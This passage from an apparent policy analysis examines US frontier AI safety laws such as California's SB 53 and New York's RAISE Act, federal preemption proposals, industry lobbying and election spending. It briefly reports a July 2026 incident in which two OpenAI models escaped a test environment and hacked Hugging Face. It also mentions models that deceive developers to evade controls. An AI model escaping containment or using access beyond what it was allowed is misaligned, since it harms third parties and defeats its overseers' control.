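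A program-wide delay gives California no particular reason to repeal SB 53, since repeal would not release the state's share. If NTIA spends more of the remainder on connections, the administration may also have less non-deployment money to withhold. But uncertainty can still influence a legislature considering a new AI law, because legislators cannot rule out losing the money later.

Only the FTC has produced a document, and it concerns bias. In July, the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to propose its policy statement, which uses Colorado's law as its example. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory that users expect an AI system to pursue the goals they give it, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the system toward another goal, even to comply with state law. Ordinary errors do not count as deception, and a company can avoid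 liability by telling users clearly what its model is designed to do.

The FTC thinks its theory also applies to Colorado's replacement law, because a developer could still be liable for a customer's discriminatory use of its product and might alter the product to reduce that risk. The theory has little force against a frontier safety law. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about making nerve agents and describes that safeguard in its published framework, the state has made the company more open about how it steers the model, which is close to what the FTC asks for. The framework might not be prominent enough for the FTC, which warns against disclosures "buried in terms of service", but the company could add a clearer notice without breaking state law. Arnold & Porter also notes that state rules on transparency and risk management can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure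 to users.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the FTC that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. The group also said that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left in place.

### Lawsuits against SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, and Jung's June commentary calls the Colorado case its first legal challenge and mentions no other. Later suits are possible, but New York spent November registering developers and building an enforcement unit, which suggests it expected the RAISE Act to take effect on time. The most similar case is xAI's suit over California's training-data law.

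The task force can bring such a suit. LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, reads the order as letting it use any legal basis available to the department, including the dormant Commerce Clause. A good basis is harder to find, because no federal AI statute conflicts with either law and the department could not reuse its equal protection claim from Colorado. A free-speech claim would belong mainly to the developers, who have little to gain from a suit. The largest ones already publish safety frameworks, and a company that sued to avoid describing its safeguards would invite questions about them. The RAISE Act has not taken effect, so nobody has faced a penalty under it.

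### The free-speech argument against risk disclosure

A developer that sued would probably first attack the requirements to publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments. It could reuse xAI's argument from Colorado that the lenient *Zauderer* test does not apply to disclosures that concern a disputed subject and are not advertising. It could add that the state laws also cover models the company uses only internally.

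Besides *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the challenger could cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which the same appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court thought the requirement forced companies to give opinions on a contested question. The businesses would have given those reports to the state rather than the public, so confidentiality alone may not protect the quarterly summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires from the same objection.

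California could reply that both cases concerned a company's views on lawful speech by other people, such as hate speech or content unsuitable for children. A safety framework mostly concerns the company's own product, and SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from writing that it considers a catastrophe very unlikely. The argument is weaker when a developer tests whether a model will give dangerous instructions, since the model's answers may themselves be protected speech, although requiring a developer to describe a test is different from dictating what the model may say.

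A 2019 decision from the same court, *CTIA v. City of Berkeley*, also helps the states. It let the city require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation exposure, although the industry denied that phones were dangerous. The court applied the lenient test even though the city's aim was to protect health and safety rather than prevent deception. California could argue that a company can likewise describe its safety procedures accurately without agreeing that the danger is real. However, the Berkeley notice was short and drew on existing federal rules, while a frontier framework is long and requires judgment.

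These arguments would threaten some duties more than others. A report that someone has stolen model weights is a statement of fact, and a court would probably uphold the duty to make it. The duty to describe existing safeguards is nearly as secure. The duty to summarize risk assessments is the most vulnerable, because it requires developers to state conclusions about a disputed danger. A court could block that duty and leave the rest of the statute in force. The public would then still know what a developer had promised to test for, but would learn the results only if the developer chose to disclose them.

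### The June 2026 order on advanced AI

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed a second order that treats the most capable models as a security problem. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasizes defending government systems and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The order also asks developers to give the federal government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Federal agencies will develop classified benchmarks for such models, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

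Participation is voluntary. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), the order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access. Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, who had already left his White House post, raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

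The administration's view of the danger had changed since the November 2025 draft, which dismissed the catastrophic risk behind SB 53 as speculation. Seven months later, the president asked to see some models before their release because of what they might do in a cyberattack. This request goes further than SB 53 and the RAISE Act in one respect, because neither law gives officials access to unreleased models. But it responds to a narrower set of risks, since the state laws also cover biological weapons and models that escape human control.

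The administration's view of binding rules changed much less. The June order relies on cooperation and keeps it at the federal level, which is consistent with the calls to Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee earlier in the year. Skadden suggests that the voluntary scheme could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, but that would give the administration as much reason to preempt state laws as to tolerate them.

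The order does not displace the state laws in the meantime. A developer can give federal officials access to a new model for a month and then publish the transparency report that California requires. If the classified tests revealed something sensitive, SB 53 would let the company redact it from the report on national security grounds.

In court, the order could help either side. California could cite it as evidence that the federal government takes the risks of frontier models seriously, which would support the state's interest in disclosure. A developer could cite it to argue that voluntary cooperation works and that the state has no need to compel speech. California would answer that the public learns nothing from confidential federal testing about how a company manages its risks.

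## What companies and trade groups say they want overridden, and where they spend

Companies and trade groups have asked for federal preemption since early 2025, but they complain about different state laws. Business groups whose members use AI object mainly to Colorado's SB 24-205 and other rules on automated decisions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has attacked both Colorado's act and the RAISE Act. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and now wants Congress to base a national law on it. A super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) funded by AI investors and executives chose the RAISE Act's sponsor as its first target.

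### Andreessen Horowitz and rules on development

Andreessen Horowitz says it speaks for "Little Tech", meaning start-ups and independent developers. In February 2025 its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued that regulators should stay far away from model development, according to Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). The firm wants Congress to govern the national market for AI models and states to police harmful uses, such as fraud and discrimination.

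Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) made a constitutional argument for this preference in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They criticized the RAISE Act, Colorado's SB 24-205 and California's AB 1018, a bill that would have required developers to test their systems for disparate impact. They did not name SB 53, which Governor Newsom had not yet signed.

Perault and Ramaswamy start from the Supreme Court's pork decision, *Ross*. The Court stressed that farmers could adapt all their operations to California's rule, set aside part of their production for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack these options. If a customer builds a service in New York on a Texas company's model, New York law could apply to the Texas company. A developer that releases its model openly cannot control where people use it. A developer also cannot write a safety protocol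 for one state only, or pass the cost on to users who pay nothing. Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt that such laws do much good, because a malicious developer could complete the paperwork and still release a harmful product.

The point about geography applies well to the RAISE Act, but the point about small companies does not. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that state proposals would force every open-source developer to comply. The version of the RAISE Act they were discussing applied only to developers that had spent $100 million on computing, so an ordinary start-up would have had no duties under it. Colorado's act had no such threshold for developers. The point about small companies is therefore stronger against algorithmic discrimination laws, although discrimination is one of the harms the firm wants states to address.

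Andreessen Horowitz can reply that it objects to the method of regulation. In its view, a state should use generally applicable laws to punish a lender that discriminates, and should not require advance assessments from the company that built the lender's software. That position is consistent, but Colorado's act put its heaviest duties on the lender rather than the developer.

In *The Evidence Gap* (April 2026), Ramaswamy and Perault conceded a weakness in the legal theory. The *Pike* test requires judges to compare a state law's costs with its benefits, but judges rarely have systematic data on either. They proposed that legislators publish estimates of both with each AI bill, that a White House office analyze state laws, and that companies report their compliance costs anonymously. Seven months earlier, Ramaswamy and Perault had claimed that the costs of many state AI laws "far outweigh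 local benefits", which seems hard to support without such data.

Other opponents of state laws also took up the Commerce Clause. The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote a memo, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for a business group called the American Innovators Network nine days before Trump signed the December 2025 order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026), argues that the order conflicts with how courts have developed the doctrine.

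### OpenAI's change of position

In March 2025, OpenAI urged the federal government to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). OpenAI did not distinguish between frontier safety laws and algorithmic discrimination laws in that request.

OpenAI's next request concerned only frontier rules. In August 2025, while California's legislature was working on SB 53, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote to Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to let the federal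 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models. The proposal would therefore have required little new from OpenAI, but California did not go as far as the company asked.

By May 2026, industry-friendly legislation had stalled in Congress and OpenAI was lobbying state by state for similar frontier laws, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026). Lehane calls this plan "reverse federalism". OpenAI also endorsed Illinois's approach, which requires outside audits on top of the duties in California and New York.

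OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that Congress use SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the foundation of a federal law. That law would add yearly independent audits and, later, compulsory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before release, though CAISI could not block a release. Congress would then preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". States would keep their role in areas such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

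OpenAI can therefore support SB 53 and still want to displace it. The company accepts the statute's contents but wants them in a federal law that states could not add to. As written, OpenAI's proposal covers only frontier risks, so it would not displace a law like Colorado's. It does not list algorithmic discrimination among the laws to preempt or among the subjects expressly left to the states.

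OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws until Congress acts. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argued that such laws could create a national standard in practice and warned legislators against "policy creep" beyond the shared elements.

A month later, OpenAI itself urged California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to require stronger cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The request followed a July 2026 incident in which two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and one on AI-driven biological threats (Nair, 2026).

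Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could form a "moat" around established developers, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He added that the protections might also be necessary. The moat argument applies only weakly to SB 53 as it stands, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the main duties. The argument would be stronger if California extended the new requirements to smaller developers.

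OpenAI may care as much about the stability of the rules as about their cost. The original RAISE Act would have given developers a second, stricter set of duties on top of California's. After New York rewrote it to match California's law, a company that complied with one had done most of the work needed to comply with the other.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic supported frontier legislation earlier than OpenAI did. It tentatively backed an amended version of SB 1047 in 2024, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), and endorsed SB 53 a year later. In 2026 it circulated a federal bill that would override some state laws, so it does not oppose all preemption.

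Google's and Meta's positions on individual statutes are less clear. MultiState judged the major developers' attitude to SB 53 as a group, not company by company, and Google's lobbying before the December order does not show which laws it most wanted to remove.

Developers had reason to tolerate the frontier safety laws that passed. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law.

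### Business groups and rules on automated decisions

The US Chamber of Commerce has a different main complaint. On November 18, 2025, the day before the White House circulated its draft order, two of the Chamber's technology specialists, Crenshaw and Richards (2025), published an economic case for a federal standard. They gave most space to Colorado's act. They also attacked the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, which they said would cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. They wrote that these rules, together with new privacy and cybersecurity rules, would cost a small business in California nearly $16,000 a year.

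Crenshaw and Richards listed California among the states with AI proposals they saw as threatening, but the California rules they described concern hiring, lending, health care and education. They did not mention SB 53, which Newsom had signed seven weeks earlier. They also complained about a New York bill on the governor's desk that "aims to hamper AI investment". This was probably the RAISE Act, though they did not name the bill or describe its contents. The Chamber wants states to keep enforcing their existing laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination.

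Groups for small developers disagree about which kind of law is worse. S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025) quotes the App Association, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, warning of "mountains of fees" if every state copied Colorado's law. Its writer, Morgan Stevens, acknowledged that the full economic effect was uncertain. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, instead criticized the RAISE Act, arguing that audit and transparency rules for large models would make it harder for start-ups to build products. Any effect on most start-ups would be indirect, through the price or availability of a larger company's model.

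The trade group Tech:NYC was satisfied with the amended RAISE Act. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), the group called alignment with California's law "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

| Company or group | State rules it singled out | What it wanted | Position on frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | RAISE Act, Colorado's SB 24-205, California's AB 1018 | Congress governs models; states police harmful uses | Attacked the original RAISE Act |
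| OpenAI | California's planned frontier rules in 2025; SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 in 2026 | At first, credit for other commitments; now a federal law modeled on the three | Lobbied against SB 53, now backs all three |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 and SB 53, both favorably | Frontier safety legislation | Endorsed SB 53 |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Colorado's SB 24-205, California's rules on automated decisions | One federal framework | Criticized a New York bill, probably the RAISE Act |
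| App Association | Laws like Colorado's | Relief from 50 sets of rules | None in its comments on Colorado |
| Engine | RAISE Act | Fewer burdens on start-ups | Opposed the original RAISE Act |
| Tech:NYC | RAISE Act | Alignment between states | Welcomed the amended act |

Most of these positions follow from who would bear the cost. Colorado's act would have applied to thousands of employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and hospitals, the kinds of business that a chamber of commerce represents. Many of them had never had to document how they used software. By contrast, SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of developers.

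Companies that sell business software have interests closer to those of deployers. A firm that makes a hiring tool had duties under Colorado's act, but it has none under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model. It therefore has a direct reason to fight algorithmic discrimination laws and little reason to fight frontier safety laws.

Cost explains the opposition from Andreessen Horowitz and Engine less well, because the frontier law they opposed exempted most of the companies they speak for. They may have feared the precedent, since a legislature that has agreed to regulate AI development can later lower the threshold. A start-up investor also hopes that its companies will grow past the threshold.

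### The count of 1,000 state bills

Advocates of preemption, including Sacks, often cite more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. Crenshaw and Richards put the number at more than 1,100. The number is accurate if it includes every bill that concerns AI in some way, but most of them would not regulate AI companies, and few became law.

The 136 new laws MultiState counted came from 1,136 bills, according to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). To track legislation for hundreds of clients with different interests, the firm defined "AI-related" broadly. Its final 2025 total was 1,208 bills and 144 laws, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024, according to its *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*.

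A University of Florida project sorted the 2025 state AI bills by theme, and the largest group, 20 percent, dealt with the public sector's own use of AI, according to AEI, a think tank. Estimates of how many bills would regulate business vary with the definition. PYMNTS (2025), a business news site, reported about 450 bills aimed at the private sector. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, counted only a few dozen as substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

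The most useful breakdown for comparing the two kinds of law is the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025). The group, which studies privacy and technology policy, counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210 in 42 states, of which 11 had become law by October and nine more were waiting for a governor's decision. The Future of Privacy Forum divided them by subject, with these shares among others:

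| Subject | Share of bills |
|---|---|
| Automated decisions and high-risk AI | 11.7% |
| Generative AI | 10.9% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| Health | 8.8% |
| AI safety | 5.4% |
| Chatbots | 3.8% |
| Frontier and foundation models | 2.9% |

Bills on automated decisions and employment, the subjects closest to Colorado's act, made up 21.3 percent, about seven times the share for frontier models. The gap would be smaller if some of the bills listed under "AI safety" also concerned frontier developers. Even so, the patchwork businesses complain about contains far more rules on particular uses of AI than frontier safety laws.

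*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, found that 26 of the 136 state AI laws enacted in 2025 placed mandates directly on AI companies. Of the 276 state laws it reviewed from 2023 to 2025, 82 dealt with deepfakes, 43 were budget measures, and 24 covered automated decisions or algorithmic discrimination. Only 33 of the 276, in 12 states, contained rules specific to developers or deployers.

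Only two of the year's laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were comprehensive frontier safety laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. They make up about 1.4 percent of MultiState's final total. Other laws, such as those on chatbots, also apply to companies like OpenAI because of the products they sell, not because they train frontier models.

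Companies have to track a growing number of state AI bills that may never pass. Legislators in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 by March 2026, according to Ramaswamy and Perault. Tracking them is a real expense for a small firm without lawyers, but it is a weak argument for overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which are nearly identical and do not bind small firms.

### The estimate of 40,000 lost jobs

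The other widely used number covers only Colorado. It comes from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group that supports free enterprise and was founded by business and community leaders. Evans and Langworthy cited the number when they asked the Commerce Department to list the state's law, and the US Chamber used it in November 2025.

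The authors did not measure what compliance would cost. They assumed that SB 24-205 would raise production costs by 1 percent in six sectors and entered that figure in REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. In the model, higher costs make Colorado firms less competitive, so they sell less, invest less and employ fewer people. The losses for 2030 were:

| Sector | Jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|
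| Health care | Over 13,300 |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | Over 11,000 |
| Financial services | Nearly 10,000 |
| Insurance | Nearly 2,600 |
| Education | Over 1,440 |
| Legal services | Over 1,000 |

These total roughly 40,000. The result depends almost entirely on the 1 percent figure, which Young and colleagues call highly conservative. They chose it partly because they had little data and partly to show that even a "minimal cost burden" would do serious harm. But 1 percent of everything a sector spends is a large sum. For a hospital, that spending includes nurses, drugs and buildings, although the law concerned only AI that plays a substantial part in consequential decisions.

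The report also estimates job losses from compliance in hiring and other personnel decisions alone. This estimate also rests on an assumption, which is that employers across the state would spend up to 10 percent more on personnel technology, or $99.4 million. With that input, the model projected a loss of 1,480 jobs in 2030, less than 4 percent of the headline figure. The estimate doesn't cover the whole law, because it leaves out decisions such as loans and insurance claims, but it shows how much the projected job loss depends on the model's inputs.

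Two further choices raise the estimate. The paper applies the same increase across each sector, though the act treated many banks as compliant and exempted small deployers from its most expensive duties. It also lists as affected some tasks that the act would hardly have touched, such as teachers' use of computers and audio-visual aids in presentations.

The estimate mostly leaves out effects on consumers, as the paper acknowledges. It does not count the benefit to a loan applicant who gets a wrong income figure corrected, or to a worker who gets a job that a biased model would have denied her. Because it covers only costs, it cannot show whether the law would have done more harm than good.

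A second figure from the same report, 30,359 jobs lost through the technology sector, has an even weaker basis. Research on the European Union's privacy law had found that the amount investors put into an average venture deal fell by 39.6 percent. The report applied that drop to venture capital in Colorado and estimated a loss of 764 jobs. To reach 30,359, it assumed a similar cut of 40 percent in the whole technology sector's contribution to economic growth, which the research on venture deals does not support. At the end of June, six weeks after the law's repeal, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) was still circulating a commentary with the rounded figure of 30,000 jobs.

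The US Chamber then extended the estimates to the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" from Colorado's law, and calculated that a similar decline nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs. Young and colleagues had described the 1% decline as an assumption, not a projection. They took the figure from another think tank's study of Florida and estimated what would follow if the decline occurred in Colorado.

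Colorado's legislature repealed the act before it took effect, so nobody can test the forecast. The estimate is best read as an illustration of what a 1 percent rise in costs would do. It does not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not regulate how hospitals, landlords or lenders use AI.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Technology companies spent millions of dollars lobbying against the bill, according to Gounardes's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). They won much of what they wanted. IAPP reported that the governor scaled back developers' duties after industry pressure. By then, Bores was running for an open congressional seat in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan.

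Leading the Future, a super PAC network, formed in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Its first target was Bores, and its first advertisement attacked his support for AI regulation, according to a news report reproduced by the Longterm Wiki. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* also reported that the super PAC objected to his record of regulating AI in the state legislature.

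The attacks began in December 2025, more than six months before the primary. By March 2026 the network had spent $1.95 million on them, against $602,208 from a group supporting Bores, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Bores did not buy his own first advertisement until May 11, The Verge (2026) reported. Spending then rose steeply on both sides:

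| Spending by AI-linked groups | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.15 million |
| Groups linked to Anthropic, for Bores | $19.26 million |
| Total | $27.41 million |

Federal election figures in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* show that spending for Bores was more than twice the spending against him. Much of the support came through Public First Action, a group that favors stronger AI safeguards and had received $20 million from Anthropic, according to The Verge.

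Bores lost the June 23 primary with 35 percent of the vote to 39.1 percent for Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Lasher was the favorite and had his own outside support, including $10 million in spending backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and promised on election night not to take his cues from either side of the AI industry.

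NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. It is doubtful how much the super PAC influenced the result. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him prominent. Calvin is not neutral, but Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, who had criticized AI money in politics and whose transparency bill the White House had opposed, won his state Senate race the same day.

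The spending matters more as evidence of the funders' priorities than for its effect on the vote. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future had spent about $24 million in the election cycle by then, so about a third of it went toward defeating the sponsor of one frontier safety law. Public arguments for preemption had focused on "woke" AI, Colorado's AI law and the burden on small businesses, but this campaign's funders gave far more attention to a law that binds a few large developers.

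Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that investors created the super PAC in response to Anthropic's growing involvement in state AI laws, which began in earnest with the frontier safety bill SB 1047. He also described the spending as a signal to other politicians that the industry will target anyone who leads a push for regulation without its input.

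That account would help explain why Leading the Future attacked Bores even though, according to Newsday (2026), it had opposed the original RAISE Act but accepted the amended version that became law. Removing him from the race could have kept a knowledgeable advocate of stricter rules out of the Congress that may write the federal ones. It could also have discouraged legislators elsewhere from starting with a bill as strong as his first draft, though it could not have changed New York's law.

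One race is not enough to show which kind of law the industry as a whole most wants to override. Super PACs choose among the candidates who are running, and Bores was well known for a frontier law. The donors were also AI investors and executives, who have more at stake in frontier rules than a bank or a retailer does. Businesses that use AI pursued their complaints about Colorado's law through chambers of commerce and the state legislature, and by May 2026 they had won most of what they wanted there. OpenAI's position is also mixed, because the company was urging Congress to build on the RAISE Act while its president was helping to fund the campaign against the act's sponsor.

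## The 2026 federal proposals and the line between building and using AI

The federal proposals of early and mid-2026 were more selective than the 2025 moratorium bills, which would have blocked nearly every state law written for AI. Two of the three main proposals distinguished development rules, which govern how a company builds and tests an AI model, from use rules, which govern what people do with the model afterwards. Frontier safety laws consist mostly of development rules, so this distinction put them at greater risk of preemption than algorithmic discrimination laws, although the only state law named in the December 2025 order was Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law.

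Before the White House proposed this division, Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to govern models and states to police harmful uses. A draft statute by Dean Ball, the former administration adviser, takes a similar approach. Ball objects to state rules on "model design, training, evaluation, or release" and would leave uses of AI and generally applicable laws to the states.

### The White House recommendations

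On March 20, 2026, three months after the December order called for a preemption bill, the administration published a list of recommendations to Congress. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It then sets out what states may and may not do:

- They may not "regulate AI development", because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.
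- They may not "unduly burden" Americans' use of AI for activity that would be lawful without it.
- They may not penalize AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".
- They keep their "laws of general applicability", including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They also keep their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI.

The ban on regulating development would remove most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California could argue that SB 53 only requires disclosure, but the law also requires a large developer to follow its published framework, which covers how the company tests a model before releasing it. The recommendations call for national security agencies to build expertise on frontier models and consult developers about the risks, but they propose no duties for developers to replace those in the state laws, and they oppose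 any new federal body to write AI rules.

The same phrase, "AI development," could also cover part of Colorado's laws. The recommendations don't define it or limit it to large models, so it could include a software vendor's work on a hiring tool. SB 24-205 required such vendors to take reasonable care against discrimination, and its replacement, SB 26-189, still requires technical documentation from them.

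The second phrase concerns deployers. An employer who rejects an applicant after reading a résumé generally doesn't have to explain the decision. Under SB 26-189, an employer who relies on an AI score to make the same decision must describe the system's role within 30 days. Because this requirement burdens an activity that is lawful without AI, the law's survival would depend on whether the burden is "undue", and the recommendations include no test for deciding that.

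The third phrase matters more for discrimination laws than for catastrophic risk laws. Colorado's replacement law sets rules for how courts divide fault between a developer and an employer when the employer's use of a tool is discriminatory, and the developer could argue that its share is a penalty for someone else's conduct. SB 53 penalizes developers for their own failures to publish or follow a framework or to make required reports, even if a criminal later misuses the model.

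### A disparate impact rule written only for AI

The White House's wording is hardest to apply to a state law that prohibits disparate impact from AI systems but does not mention human decisions. Illinois HB 3773, which bans discriminatory uses of AI by employers, is close to such a law.

Such a rule probably doesn't qualify as a law of general applicability. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found that experts agree on little about the term except that such a law does not single out AI. HB 3773 is part of a general civil rights statute, but the provision names AI, and a court would probably look at the provision rather than the whole statute. The White House's examples of general laws also leave out civil rights, though the word "including" suggests that the list is incomplete.

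A state law that loses that protection isn't necessarily preempted, because the second phrase covers only burdens on activity that would be *lawful* without AI. Federal employment law already forbids an employer from using a written test that screens out more women than men and has nothing to do with the job. A state rule against an AI system that does the same thing burdens no lawful activity, so the phrase does not apply to it.

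If a state's general insurance law forbids only intentional discrimination, a human underwriter could lawfully apply a neutral rule that happens to hurt one group, but an insurer that built the same rule into a model would violate the state's AI law. The White House's phrase targets that difference.

The result therefore depends on the general discrimination law that already covers each activity. SB 24-205 reached only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, which arguably tied it to existing law and would have helped its core duty survive preemption. Its requirements for impact assessments and notices would have been harder to defend, because decisions made without AI don't require them. A state could avoid the problem by banning disparate impact in all decisions, human or automated, but it would then regulate many more businesses and face more opposition.

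### Senator Blackburn's draft

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released a 291-page discussion draft of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act two days before the White House published its recommendations. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that she had criticized proposals to limit state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. Her bill's many new federal rules include a duty of care for AI developers, protections for children and artists, and audits for bias against political views, according to *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). The Energy Department would evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control, and developers that refused to take part could face fines of at least $1 million a day.

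The draft divides state and federal authority by subject, with no general line between development and use. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that some of the draft's titles override conflicting state laws, while others let states offer greater protection. A savings clause covering the whole draft exempts from preemption any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". The firm expected many state laws on bias audits and algorithmic accountability to survive. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) also judged the draft's preemption narrower than the White House wanted.

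The main uncertainty is whether Blackburn's plan would preempt frontier safety laws. Before she released the text, the National Law Review reported that it would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The two law firms' accounts of the March text do not mention such a clause. Without one, SB 53 could largely coexist with the Energy Department's program, since a developer can both publish a safety framework and submit its model for federal testing.

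### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Two more members from each party supported its release. Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan joined because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was announced in April.

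Section 121 of the draft would bar state and local governments for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release.

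The draft would also preserve state laws of general applicability and common-law claims, such as suits over defective products. It would preserve state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including the "offering, or use of any artificial intelligence system, product, or service". McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) told companies that use AI to expect most of their obligations under state employment, privacy and consumer law to continue.

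*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the draft, states that it would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and would preempt California's training-data law and part of its law on labeling AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In both cases the state could no longer enforce its own statute. But Congress would copy much of the three safety laws into federal law, and state attorneys general could help enforce the federal version.

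| Subject | State frontier safety laws | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | The same, with power for the Commerce Department to set minimum quality |
| Outside audits | Illinois only | Every six months, by auditors with a federal license |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
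| Model that deceives its developer to evade controls | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Not in the definition of an incident |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Ownership filings | New York and Illinois | None |

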